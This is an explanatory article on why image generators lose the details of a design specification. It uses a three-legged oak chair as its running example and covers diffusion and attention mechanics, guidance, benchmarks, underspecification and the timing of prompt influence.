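# Why text-to-image models lose the details of a design specification, and what users do about it

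## How does an image generator turn a prompt into a picture?

A text-to-image model, or image generator, is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reported that people make 4 billion images a week with that company's products alone. The pictures usually show the right subject in roughly the right form, but they get exact details right less often.

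Suppose a furniture designer wants a picture of a chair that nobody has built yet. The chair is oak, with three legs, five vertical slats in the back, a blue cushion, white piping on the cushion, an armrest on the left only, brass feet, and "No. 7" carved in the top rail. This specification has eight requirements, each a single detail that someone could check by looking at the picture.

A typical near miss is an oak chair with four legs, six slats and two armrests. The cushion is blue with white piping, the feet are brass and the carving reads correctly, so the picture meets five of the eight requirements. The picture may be excellent, but a workshop can't use it because a chair built from it would not match the specification.

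### From noise to pixels

The steps are easiest to follow in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model from 2022 that researchers have studied closely since. It is a diffusion model, which makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2024) sets out the model's parts in formulas, then tests how the prompt takes effect. Newer systems have replaced some of these parts, but much of the vocabulary used for image generators comes from this model.

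Training comes first. Engineers take an image with a caption and mix random noise into it. If $x_0$ is the clean image and $\epsilon$ the noise, the mixture at step $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ sets the proportions of the mixture, which is almost all image when the number is near 1 and almost all noise when it is near 0. A neural network receives the mixture and the caption and predicts the noise. Training adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between its prediction and the added noise. After training on many captioned images, the network can take a field of static and the words "oak chair" and predict which part of the static to remove. The objective has no term for the number of legs or the side an armrest is on, so the network learns such details only as far as they help it predict noise.

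The designer's prompt goes to the text encoder, which splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses an encoder called CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. CLIP processes text from left to right, so in "a blue cushion with white piping", the vector for "cushion" can include information about "blue" but not about "white piping", which comes later. The rest of the system receives only these vectors, not the sentence. Ball, in *AI Image Generation*, traces the gibberish lettering of early generators to this stage, because a token for a whole word does not show how to spell it. Ball considers that problem mostly fixed, so "No. 7" is more likely to be drawn correctly now than in 2022.

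The picture starts as pure noise, and a number called the seed determines that noise. Stable Diffusion produces the same picture again if the seed, prompt and settings stay the same, but a new seed produces a different chair. A designer who has looked at one picture has therefore seen only one of the many that the prompt can produce. Another might have three legs, with or without a cushion.

Removing noise from every pixel at every step takes a lot of computing, so Stable Diffusion removes it from a latent, a compressed version of the image that a separate network expands at the end. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, the latent is a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each, or 16,384 numbers instead of 786,432. Each cell stands for a block of eight by eight pixels, and white piping seen from across a room may be narrower than one block.

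Then comes the denoising. At each step the network receives the current noisy latent and the text vectors, and it returns a prediction of the noise, $\hat{\epsilon}$. From that prediction a simple calculation gives an estimate of the clean image:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\hat{\epsilon}}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

Early on this estimate is a blur. The program does not stop there but mixes the estimate with a slightly smaller share of the predicted noise, and hands the result to the next step:

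$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_{t-1}}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_{t-1}}\,\hat{\epsilon}$$

Yi and colleagues ran 50 of these steps for each image and saw the overall shape settle early and the texture fill in later.

The prompt enters every step through an operation called attention, by which parts of the image draw information from the words. For each location in the latent, the network computes a query, and for each token of the prompt a key and a value. All of these are vectors. With $Q$, $K$ and $V$ for the queries, keys and values, and $d$ for the length of a query, the formula is

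$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^{\top}$ measures how well each location matches each token. The softmax turns those matches into weights that add up to one, and each location receives a mix of the tokens' values in proportion to the weights. Where the cushion is forming, "cushion" and "blue" should get a lot of weight and "brass" very little. The formula does not guarantee this, and if "blue" also gets a lot of weight where the frame is forming, the frame may come out bluish.

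### Guidance

Left to this procedure alone, a diffusion model follows its prompt rather loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance. During training, engineers blank out the caption for some of the images, so that the same network can predict noise with a prompt or without one. During generation the program asks for both predictions at every step and exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t, C) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

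Here $C$ stands for the text vectors, $\varnothing$ for an empty prompt, and $w$ for the guidance scale. At $w = 0$ the prompt has no effect, and at $w = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Above 1, the result goes past that prediction, further from the one without the prompt. For example, suppose the network predicts 0.20 for one number in the latent without the prompt and 0.30 with it. At $w = 7.5$, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, the result is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10, or 0.95.

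Raising $w$ amplifies the changes that the prompt makes to the prediction. Up to a point, this makes the image match the text better. It also makes images from different seeds more alike and, at high values, gives them harsh contrast and garish colour. The scale multiplies the effect of the prompt as a whole, and most of that effect may come from "oak chair". If "three legs" hardly alters the prediction, a larger $w$ enlarges that small difference along with the bigger ones, and the designer may get a chair that is clearly oak but has four legs.

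After the last step, a decoder expands the latent into pixels. It doesn't use the prompt, so if the prompt asked for five slats and the latent has six, the decoder can render the six sharply or badly but can't detect the error.

### Transformers, planning and closed designs

In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the text vectors stay the same while the image forms. Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and Qwen-Image are also diffusion models that start from a random latent, but the network that removes the noise is a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, and it processes text tokens and image tokens together in one long sequence. *Prompt Reinjection* (2026) contrasts the two designs. In the newer one, the text and image tokens influence each other at every layer, so the vector for "cushion" keeps changing as it passes through the network. This closer coupling should help with complicated prompts, but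 information about the wording can also be lost in the deeper layers because training still scores only the image side.

Since 2025 the largest companies have built image generation into the models that also hold conversations. According to Prompt Engineering Guide's *OpenAI 4o Image Generation Guide*, OpenAI confirmed that its 4o image model of that year was autoregressive. An autoregressive model produces an image piece by piece, roughly as a chatbot produces a sentence, and each new piece depends on the prompt and the pieces before it. Every piece involves some randomness, whereas a diffusion model can take all of its randomness from the starting noise.

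A model that handles language can also work on the request before it draws anything. When OpenAI launched Images 2.0 in the spring of 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* described a stage in which the model researches the prompt, plans the composition and works out where things should go relative to each other. Google makes something similar. Its developer page for Nano Banana 2, *Gemini 3.1 Flash image*, lists "thinking" among the supported features. For the chair, a planning stage might produce a view from the front left, where the single armrest and all three legs would be clearly visible.

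How much this helps with a detailed brief is less certain. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* describes a developer setting named "complexity", which controls how much planning happens before rendering. The guide demonstrates the setting with a prompt for a paper-cut illustration of a football team celebrating a championship. The prompt doesn't specify the trophy, uniforms or lettering. At low and medium complexity, a large banner stands in front of the players. At high complexity, the banner is back in the stands and only the players are in the foreground. The guide shows one image per level, so some of the difference could be due to chance. OpenAI also warns that extra planning may make little visible difference when the prompt already fixes the layout, text and style. The chair brief is much closer to that case than to the football prompt, though it still leaves the camera angle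 and the room open.

Some systems also rewrite the prompt before drawing. OpenAI's *Image generation* documentation states that its image tool "automatically optimizes text inputs". "An armrest on the left only" may therefore reach the drawing stage in different words, or with added details the designer never wrote, such as warm afternoon light. If the picture then shows armrests on both sides, the designer can't easily tell whether the requirement was lost in rewriting or in drawing.

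Users of these products also have less control in other ways. The settings table in OpenAI's guide for GPT-Image-2.6 lists size, quality, complexity, background and file format, but no seed. Without one, a developer who wants to know how a setting affects the chair has to send the same request several times and count how often the result is acceptable, which is roughly what OpenAI recommends.

Companies mostly keep secret how their newest image generators produce a picture. OpenAI described Images 2.0 as a "generalist model" and, The Next Web reported, declined to say whether it uses diffusion, an autoregressive method or a hybrid of the two. Google has published little more about Nano Banana 2. In the architecture entry of the model card, *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, Google DeepMind states only that the model builds on Gemini 3 Flash and refers readers to that model's card.

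Researchers can measure what a single word does at each layer of an open model such as Stable Diffusion or FLUX, but the secrecy around closed models means outsiders can only compare prompts with pictures. An explanation of the sixth slat that comes from an open model is therefore only a reasonable guess about a closed one until someone finds a way to test it from outside.

### The current models, and what people mean by "better"

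OpenAI's current model, GPT-Image-2.6, came out on 4 November 2026 in two versions, Flare for speed and Sunburst for detail and precise edits. OpenAI had announced its predecessor, GPT-Image-2.5, two months earlier in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (8 September 2026). Google's counterpart is Nano Banana 2.1. Gangwar (2026), in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*, reported its arrival in the Google Pics app in mid-November. ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 appeared on the Arena image leaderboard in the last full week of November in eleventh place, the highest of any Chinese model. Comparisons also regularly include Alibaba's Qwen Image 2, xAI's Grok and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 family.

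Rankings of these models mix prompt adherence with image quality. Prompt adherence is the degree to which an image shows what its prompt states. Image quality is how good the image looks, including the light, the grain of the oak, the composition and the absence of melted joints. The chair with four legs and two armrests can score near the top for quality even though it fails on adherence. A crude, flatly lit drawing with all eight details from the chair brief would score well on adherence but poorly on quality.

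Arena, the best-known leaderboard, works by blind votes. A user sees two images without the models' names and picks one, and the site turns the votes into an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on the rankings from a Chinese technology news site, reminds its readers that the scores reflect users' subjective preferences and are no absolute test of ability. When Images 2.0 appeared, it led the second-placed model by 242 points, the widest margin the image board had recorded. On the standard Elo formula, a gap of that size means winning about 80 per cent of direct comparisons:

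$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-242/400}} \approx 0.80$$

Four in five voters preferred its pictures, a very large lead. That share doesn't measure how many of those pictures had the right number of objects or parts. Some voters surely check the details, but the method doesn't require it, and a voter can choose a handsome four-legged chair over a plain three-legged one even if the prompt asked for three legs.

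Professional judges separate the two more often. In *Best AI Image Models 2026*, Rebules (2026) reported a comparison in which the image company Everypixel had thirteen production professionals assess leading models. GPT Image 2 did well on adherence and photorealism but was slow, and other models were better suited to quick exploration or controlled editing. Rebules finds that the obvious failures of weak models, such as producing four objects when the prompt asks for five, are less common among the top models, where judges increasingly disagree about which image is better.

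OpenAI's advice to developers also separates adherence from picture quality. In its *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide*, OpenAI tells developers who switch models to compare instruction following, text accuracy and unwanted changes, which are all matters of adherence. The "quality" setting in the later guide, according to OpenAI, governs how fine the detail in a picture can get, such as surface texture or tiny letters. Turning it up might give the designer crisper carving and a more convincing grain, but it doesn't control the number of legs.

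Adherence is also narrower than a disappointed user may assume, because it compares the image with the prompt, not with the specification. If the designer forgets to type "brass feet" and the image shows a chair with wooden ones, the image has still followed the prompt.

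## Was the missing detail ever stated in the prompt?

Brass feet that the designer forgot to mention are an omission in the prompt, but if the prompt asked for three legs and the chair has four, something went wrong in the system. The designer may also have had no opinion about a detail until they saw it in a picture.

Suppose the designer types the whole brief except for the feet. The picture comes back with wooden feet as well as the extra leg, slat and armrest. The cushion is navy, and the slats taper towards the top, which the designer had never thought about and now dislikes. The complaints sort like this:

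| Complaint | What the prompt contained | History of the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Four legs, six slats, two armrests | "three legs", "five vertical slats", "an armrest on the left only" | Stated, but the image does not meet it |
| Wooden feet | Nothing about feet | Intended, but unstated |
| Navy cushion, where the designer pictured sky blue | "blue" | Partly stated |
| Tapering slats | Nothing about their outline | No preference until the picture appeared |

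Some complaints are hard to classify. On a chair that faces the camera, the viewer's left is the sitter's right, so an armrest on the "wrong" side may still match the prompt. Sorting the complaints still helps because they call for different remedies. Two more words in the prompt might have fixed the feet. The prompt already gave the number of legs, so stating it was not enough. The designer had not yet imagined the taper, so no first prompt could have ruled it out.

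Wen, Hegemann and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation*, gave 128 people a design task and let them decide what to make. Half wrote and revised their own prompts, and one of them complained that "it felt like some of the prompts I wrote were ignored". The other half used a system that asked them to choose between pictures, and one said that it had drawn out "details I had not thought of". A participant in that group began with 21 words about a large bedroom with a fireplace and a four-poster bed. After six rounds, the prompt was 160 words long and included pastel murals, pop art and glossy white furniture. Wen and colleagues interpret this as the discovery of preferences, but participants may have chosen some pictures only because they disliked the alternatives more.

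People leave out details even when they have a clear goal. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) asked 76 people to describe a photograph so that a model could recreate it. The participants could look at the photograph the whole time, and their first prompts had a median length of 74 words, but they still left out details that mattered for matching the photograph.

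Experiments with a target image can't show what happens when the user has no target. *Bridging the Intention-Expression Gap* (2026) therefore ran separate tests, one with an image to match and one with only the participant's own idea, which was not yet concrete. *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025) points out that tools for improving prompts generally work only for people who start with a concrete direction.

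### The ladder of specification

Underspecification means leaving a property of the image unstated, either because the user doesn't care about it or because they hope the model will infer it. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026) argue in *Position* that ordinary language should not fully replace formal languages such as program code, using image generation as their main case study. They place underspecification on a four-rung "ladder of specification".

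Overspecification means giving more information than the listener needs, as in "a cat, not a dog". The repetition can help by lowering the risk of a misreading. Full specification means stating every relevant detail, as in code or an exact colour value. Pragmatic underspecification means omitting a detail and expecting the listener to infer it from context. Indifferent underspecification means omitting a detail because any result will do.

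Pragmatic underspecification covers several situations. The designer may have brass in mind and think it obvious. They may have a latent preference, like the dislike of tapering slats, that they discover only through trial and error. Or they may delegate a choice, such as the camera angle, trusting the model to choose well, though they would still reject a view from behind that hides the cushion. Wagner and colleagues ask whether the speaker has preferences, even implicit ones, about what is missing. If the speaker does, a wrong guess is a failure of communication; otherwise, the variation is harmless.

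The prompt omits the feet whether the designer doesn't care about them, forgot to mention them, or thought brass was obvious, but the picture must still show some kind of feet. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026) studies how diffusion models fill in such missing details, using prompts that deliberately leave out things like clothing colour, viewpoint or the number of people. A model can fill in every detail plausibly and still disappoint a user who had something else in mind.

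### How much information does a prompt have to carry?

Wagner and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why users leave things out: a precise image may take too many words to describe. Their argument follows information along a chain:

$$Y \to T \to U \to \hat{Y}$$

$Y$ is the image that the user envisions. $T$ is the task, which defines the set of all images that the user would accept. $U$ is the prompt, and $\hat{Y}$ is the image that the model makes. The model has access only to $U$, so nothing about $Y$ can reach the output unless it passes through the prompt. In information theory this gives

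$$H(Y) \ge I(Y;T) \ge I(Y;U) \ge I(Y;\hat{Y})$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about what the user wants before the user writes anything. $I(Y;U)$ is how much the prompt reduces that uncertainty, and the other terms work the same way. All of them are measured in bits. A prompt that rules out half of a set of equally likely images carries one bit, and one that rules out three quarters carries two.

How many bits a job needs depends on how fussy the user is. Wagner and colleagues define task specificity, $\sigma$, as the least information about $Y$ that the output must carry to be acceptable almost every time. If all images are equally likely, this comes down to

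$$\sigma = \log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible images}}{\text{number of acceptable images}}$$

If any image will do, $\sigma$ is zero. If only the exact image in the user's head will do, $\sigma$ equals $H(Y)$.

Next comes the cost of using English. Efficient codes give short descriptions to common things and long ones to rare things, but what is common in speech differs from what is common in pictures. Bananas in pictures are mostly yellow, yet people seldom say "yellow banana" because the colour goes without saying. The translation gap, $\Delta_{\text{trans}}$, is the average number of extra bits that this mismatch costs. Formally, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, between the images people want and the distribution implied by ordinary language. Adding it to the specificity gives a lower bound on the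 length of the prompt in bits:

$$L_{\text{NL}}(\sigma) \ge \sigma + \Delta_{\text{trans}}$$

A formal description has a different cost. It spells out the whole image even if the user would accept many others, so its length is $H(Y)$ plus whatever redundancy the format has, $R_{\text{formal}}$. Setting the two costs equal gives a crossover point:

$$\sigma^* = H(Y) + R_{\text{formal}} - \Delta_{\text{trans}}$$

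English can be shorter than the formal description only below this point, and even there the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will be.

The first half of the bound is solid, because a message can't convey more information than it contains. The second half is less convincing for loose specifications. When any image will do, an empty prompt is enough, yet the formula still adds the full translation gap. Wagner and colleagues measure the gap for descriptions of complete outputs and then apply it to partial descriptions too, so the bound makes most sense for users who want something close to one exact image. They also note that the crossover happens only if the gap is larger than the formal language's redundancy. Trial and error means that English takes more effort than the formula suggests, but a formal language takes effort to learn, which favors English.

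### Five objects in 220 bits

Take a picture that is 1,024 pixels wide and 1,024 high. The centre of an object can sit on any of 1,048,576 pixels, which is $2^{20}$, so an exact position takes 20 bits. Standard digital colour has $2^{24}$ values, so one exact colour takes 24. Five objects with an exact position and colour each therefore need

$$5 \times (20 + 24) = 220 \text{ bits}$$

Everyday English conveys only a small part of that. If "in the middle" picks out one of nine equal regions and "blue" one of eleven equally common colours, the region conveys about 3.2 bits and the colour about 3.5. "A blue cushion in the middle" therefore conveys fewer than 7 of the 44 bits for that object, and five such phrases convey about 33 of the 220.

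English can be exact, but it gets long. "The centre of the cushion is five hundred and twelve pixels from the left edge and six hundred and forty from the top, and its colour has red at fifty-eight, green at one hundred and ten and blue at one hundred and sixty-five" takes about 225 characters. Typed as data, the same facts are "cushion 512,640 #3A6EA5", which takes 23. An English sentence that borrows the digits and the colour code can be nearly as short, but it is then a mixture of English and formal notation. Wagner and colleagues recommend roughly this, with ordinary language for the parts where the user is flexible and something more exact for the rest.

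Gong and Gong (2026), in *Making Language the Low-Rate Code of Vision*, estimated that a thirty-word caption carries about 100 nats (some 144 bits) of information. Specifying the positions and colours of five objects would take more than that, even without naming the objects.

Typed coordinates help only if the model has learned to use them. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a ByteDance study, examines what happens when a model has learned this. In one demonstration, a model recreated a single picture from increasingly detailed descriptions, with the seed held fixed. Four prose captions of increasing length produced about equally close copies. Structured descriptions, with labelled fields for details such as materials, relations and the box each object occupies, produced closer copies as the researchers added more fields.

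The longer prose captions mostly elaborated on objects and relationships that the shorter ones already covered. Chen and colleagues also trained models on 15 sets of captions and measured how much information about the picture each set contained. Training error fell as the information increased, and prose and structured captions followed the same trend. The structured form probably helps by making the writer fill in facts that prose leaves out. A longer prompt for the chair would therefore need new facts about the chair, and a second sentence on the beauty of the oak would probably not help.

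### Does anyone need that much precision?

Wagner and colleagues illustrate the limit with a small colour image of 250 by 250 pixels. There are $2^{1{,}500{,}000}$ possible images of that size. With an alphabet of 32 characters, a text would need 300,000 characters to single out any one of them, which is about the length of a novel.

Nearly all of those images are coloured static that nobody would ask for, as the paper partly concedes. The compressed code that Gong and Gong use for images of 256 by 256 pixels takes about 2,500 nats, or 25 times their estimate for a thirty-word caption. At that rate, a 750-word caption would hold as much information as the code. This understates how many words would be needed to specify a picture, because the code relies on a decoder that has already learned what pictures look like, and it does not reproduce every pixel exactly. Even so, the text needed would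 be closer in length to a few pages than to a novel.

Most users need to specify far less than the whole picture. Suppose each object in the five-object example may sit anywhere within a block of 64 by 64 pixels, and its colour may be any of the nearest 262,144 shades, one sixty-fourth of the total. Each object's position then takes 8 bits and its colour 6, so the five objects need 70 bits instead of 220. Pranav M R and colleagues note that pixel-scale prompts are almost never needed. They think a good prompt states what is essential, and that people often go wrong by leaving the wrong things out.

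Shared context further reduces how much the prompt has to specify, because a detail that is already likely takes almost no information to convey. If 99 in 100 people who ask for a chair want four legs and the other wants three, "four legs" carries about 0.01 bits and can safely be omitted, while "three legs" carries about 6.6 bits and has to be in the prompt. If the model had the workshop's last twenty chairs as context, and they all had brass feet, the designer could leave that detail out as well.

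How well models fill in details missing from a prompt depends heavily on the kind of detail. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested language models from 2024 and early 2025 on writing tasks such as travel advice and product descriptions. In 41.1 per cent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98 per cent of the time. That share was 70.7 per cent for formatting conventions and 22.9 per cent for requirements that applied only under certain conditions.

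Pranav M R and colleagues got a much lower figure for pictures. They removed details from long descriptions of photographs and had a small language model restore the descriptions without asking questions. It recovered 14.8 per cent of the missing details. A larger model might do better, but the details would be hard for anyone to guess, since many don't follow from the rest of the photograph. The chair brief is probably more like the photographs than like the formatting conventions, because a designer writes a brief to say how the chair differs from the usual one.

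Relying on inference is also risky when a company updates its model. Yang and colleagues found that after these updates, large drops in performance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. A workshop that counts on brass feet appearing by default could lose them in the same way. Stating everything also has a drawback, because the language models followed each instruction less reliably as the number of instructions grew, with drops of up to 19 per cent.

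The length bound also assumes that the prompt is the user's only way to convey the design to the model. Many systems also accept images, such as a photograph of the fabric or a rough sketch of the frame. *The Describe-Then-Generate Bottleneck* (2025) gives a rough measure of how much is lost when an image is put into words. Gemini 2.5 Flash described images and then generated new ones from its own descriptions, producing 150 pairs. Measures of visual similarity showed perceptual loss in 99.3 per cent of pairs and structural loss in 91.5 per cent. These figures probably overstate the loss from description, because the instruction was only to "Describe the Image" and a new random start can change a picture even when the description is perfect. Still, a photograph of the fabric would probably convey the cushion's weave better than a paragraph would.

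### When the prompt was long enough

The length bound can explain why the designer left out the exact curve of the top rail, but not why the model drew a fourth leg when the prompt specified three. The full chair brief fits into 34 words, and picking out one of eight equally likely leg counts takes only 3 bits.

Gong and Gong found the same pattern in recent image models using GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts that ask for particular objects, counts, colours and positions. The comparison models that scored at least 0.80 overall scored 0.99 or 1.00 on drawing a single object, but all except one scored below 0.65 on counting or on position. GenEval's prompts state the counts and positions, so these failures can't be due to details that users left out.

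Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, split the user's shortfall into two parts. Let $r$ be a function that scores images by how well they serve one user's goal. $X$ is the set of all possible images, and $S_m$ is the set that model $m$ can produce. The best score in each set is $r^*_X$ and $r^*_{S_m}$, and $h(m,r)$ is the image that the user actually ends up with. Then

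$$r^*_X - r(h(m,r)) = \underbrace{r^*_X - r^*_{S_m}}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{r^*_{S_m} - r(h(m,r))}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

The producibility gap is the difference between the best image imaginable and the best one the model can make, and no prompt can close it. The steerability gap is the difference between the best image the model can make and the one the user gets.

An image of the chair scores one point for each requirement it meets, so a perfect image scores 8. Suppose the model can draw everything in the brief except a single armrest, because it always draws a pair. Its best image scores 7. The image the designer actually got, with four legs, six slats and two armrests, scores 5. The producibility gap is 1 (8 − 7) and the steerability gap is 2 (7 − 5).

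Both terms matter because a model can do well on one and still be useless. A model that can make only one image is perfectly steerable, since nobody can miss its best output. Users may still get poor images from a model that can make every image if they can't find the right prompt. The two are hard to tell apart from a single picture. If one of fifty seeds gives a chair with three legs, the model can produce one, but if none does, the model may be unable to, or such chairs may just be rare.

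The steerability gap also doesn't show whether the user or the model is at fault, because it includes both details that the user forgot and stated details that the image misses. Vafa and colleagues have some evidence on this from an experiment with ten image models released between 2022 and 2024. They asked people to recreate images that the same model had already made, which removes the producibility gap. Independent judges found that 54 per cent of first prompts described the target better than they described the resulting image. This should seldom happen if a model follows its prompts closely, so a good share of the errors arose when the model turned the prompt into an image. The GenEval scores suggest that newer models still have this problem, at least with counts and positions.

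The formula also treats the user's goal as fixed. When the designer sees the tapering slats and decides against them, $r$ changes, and the same picture is worth less than before.

### What users find hard

Research on human-computer interaction starts with the user. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) is about language models, but researchers have since applied its ideas to image generators. It builds on an older account by the design theorist Donald Norman and others, which describes one gulf between what a user intends and the actions a system allows, and another between what the system shows and what the user can understand of it. A prompt box narrows the first gulf because the user only has to state an intention. But the user still has to form that intention with little help, and Subramonyam and colleagues divide this difficulty into three gaps.

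The capability gap is difficulty turning a goal into a workable task. The designer wants a picture that a workshop can build from, but may not know whether to ask for one view or several, or which dimensions to settle first. Despite its name, this gap concerns the user's planning, unlike the producibility gap, which depends on the model.

The instruction gap is the difficulty of finding words that produce the intended result. The designer may not know whether "piping" or "contrast trim" works better, or whether "left" means the wearer's left or the viewer's. Small changes in wording can alter the output substantially, so users can't easily learn the right words from one or two attempts.

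The intentionality gap appears when the user sees the output. Someone who builds or draws a chair makes dozens of small decisions along the way and ends up with a firm idea of what it should look like. A person who types a prompt skips those decisions and often has no clear standard for judging the result, so the designer who sees a handsome chair with tapering slats can't say whether it is wrong.

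Wen and colleagues wrote their own questionnaire about these gaps for their study of image generation. People who wrote their own prompts gave average ratings of 5.09 for instruction, 4.45 for capability and 3.88 for intentionality, on a scale of 1 to 7 where higher means less difficulty. Different wording of the questions might have changed the order. Taken at face value, the ratings suggest that people had less trouble telling the model what they wanted than knowing it clearly enough to judge the picture.

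## Why does the overall shape follow the prompt more readily than the details?

Even when a prompt states every requirement, the picture can plainly show an oak chair but omit the piping or garble the carving. This is partly because a diffusion model settles the large shapes in the first few steps, when the prompt has the most influence. It fills in fine texture later, when the network relies mostly on the picture that has already formed. This order can be derived from the training equation with a few lines of algebra.

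### Why noise hides fine patterns first

The Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Each pattern has a frequency, which is the number of times it repeats across the image, and a power, which is the square of its strength. The broad contrast between a dark chair and a pale wall comes from low frequencies, while wood grain and stitching need high ones.

In photographs, low frequencies hold most of the power. Rissanen, Heinonen and Solin (2022), in *Generative Modelling with Inverse Heat Dissipation*, used this fact to explain why diffusion models work from coarse to fine. The power at frequency $f$ roughly follows

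$$P(f) \propto \frac{1}{f^{\alpha}}$$

with $\alpha$ often close to 2. The random noise in a diffusion model has the same power, $N$, at every frequency.

The training mixture at step $t$ is the clean image multiplied by $\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}$ plus noise multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}$. The Fourier transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms, so the same proportions hold for each frequency on its own. The noise is independent of the image and averages to zero, so on average the two powers simply add:

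$$P_t(f) = \bar{\alpha}_t\,P(f) + (1-\bar{\alpha}_t)\,N$$

Dividing the image's share by the noise's share gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\mathrm{SNR}(f,t) = \frac{\bar{\alpha}_t}{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\cdot\frac{P(f)}{N}$$

The first factor depends only on the step and rises from nearly zero during generation, so every frequency gradually emerges from the noise. The second depends only on the frequency, so the low frequencies stay ahead at every step.

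If $\alpha = 2$, a pattern that repeats 40 times across the picture has a hundredth of the power of one that repeats 4 times, because it is ten times finer. If the coarse pattern has 100 times the power of the noise, the fine one has the same power as the noise. If a pattern becomes visible when its signal-to-noise ratio reaches 1, the coarse one emerges at $\bar{\alpha}_t \approx 0.01$ and the fine one at $\bar{\alpha}_t = 0.5$. On the usual noise schedule of Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 50 steps, the coarse pattern emerges after about 3 steps and the fine one after about 32. The threshold of 1 is arbitrary, but the first factor has to grow a hundredfold between the two events whatever the threshold.

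When noise hides a pattern, the network has to predict it. Training penalises squared error, so the network learns to predict the average of everything that could plausibly be there. White piping could run along many different lines, and the average of all of them is a faint smear. Later steps add finer patterns that fit the coarse shapes already in place.

Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Frequency Modulation for Controllable Text-driven Image Generation*, extend the derivation to models that work on a compressed latent. They assume the latent keeps the original photograph's power law, because the compression is designed to preserve an image's structure.

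The coarse-to-fine order is a product of the usual noise, though, and diffusion models can make good pictures without it. In *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025) changed the noise so that each frequency received noise in proportion to its power. Every frequency then had the same signal-to-noise ratio at each step, so none emerged first. These models did as well as ordinary ones on standard image benchmarks.

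Falck and colleagues also found that the usual noise makes fine patterns less accurate, in addition to delaying them. The standard method assumes that the uncertainty left at each denoising step follows a bell curve. On a set of small photographs, the true distribution deviated from that curve about 60 times as much at a high frequency as at a low one. With the modified noise, the deviations at the two frequencies were nearly equal.

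### When the prompt takes effect in Stable Diffusion 1.5

If the large shapes form first, the prompt has to act early to influence them. Yi and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 2,600 prompts. Of these, 1,600 consisted of an adjective and a noun, such as "a blue bird". Half of those used colours and half used textures. The other 1,000 prompts were longer and more natural.

For each word, the attention weights form a map of the places in the image that draw on that word. Yi and colleagues first traced the outlines in these maps at every step and compared them with the outlines in the finished picture. The match improved rapidly in the early steps. In one example, the maps already had the object's shape ten steps into a run of 50, so a rough version of the object must already have been there.

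Next they looked at the end-of-text token, a marker that follows the last word of the prompt. Because the text encoder works from left to right, the vector for this marker can hold information about the whole prompt. The system also fills the unused space after a short prompt with further copies of the marker. Yi and colleagues swapped these end vectors between pairs of prompts, so that the words "a brown chair" might come with the end vectors of "a blue bird". (The paper puts the number of pairs at 1,000 in its introduction and at 3,000 in its account of the experiment.)

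The pictures matched the prompt that supplied the end vectors better than the prompt that supplied the words, with average scores of 0.44 and 0.33 on a test in which a model answers questions about the picture. The end vectors mostly determined what the object was, but the words could still affect its colour, and some brown remained in the picture of the bird. Yi and colleagues suggest that a colour can be applied to whatever shape is present, whereas two different objects would conflict. Swapping the vectors only during the first few steps had almost the same effect as swapping them throughout.

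The end vectors may dominate partly because there are so many of them. "A blue bird" takes up three or so of the 76 places, and the end marker fills the rest. When Yi and colleagues repeated a prompt's words to replace some of the markers, the pictures moved back towards what the words described. The chair brief would fill roughly half of the places, so its individual words should have more influence than those of a three-word prompt.

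The last experiment removed the prompt partway through. This saves one of the two predictions that guidance needs, which roughly halves the work for each step without the prompt. The researchers generated 30,000 pictures for each setting and compared them with the pictures from a full run, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical content:

| Steps without the prompt, out of 50 | Time saved | Similarity to the full run |
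|---|---|---|
| Last 20 | 18% | 0.996 |
| Last 30 | 27% | 0.971 |
| Last 40 | 35% | 0.838 |

Yi and colleagues conclude that the prompt has most of its effect while the overall shape forms, and that the model then adds details based mainly on the image itself. Once there is a chair-shaped area of brown wood, the model can continue the grain without the word "oak".

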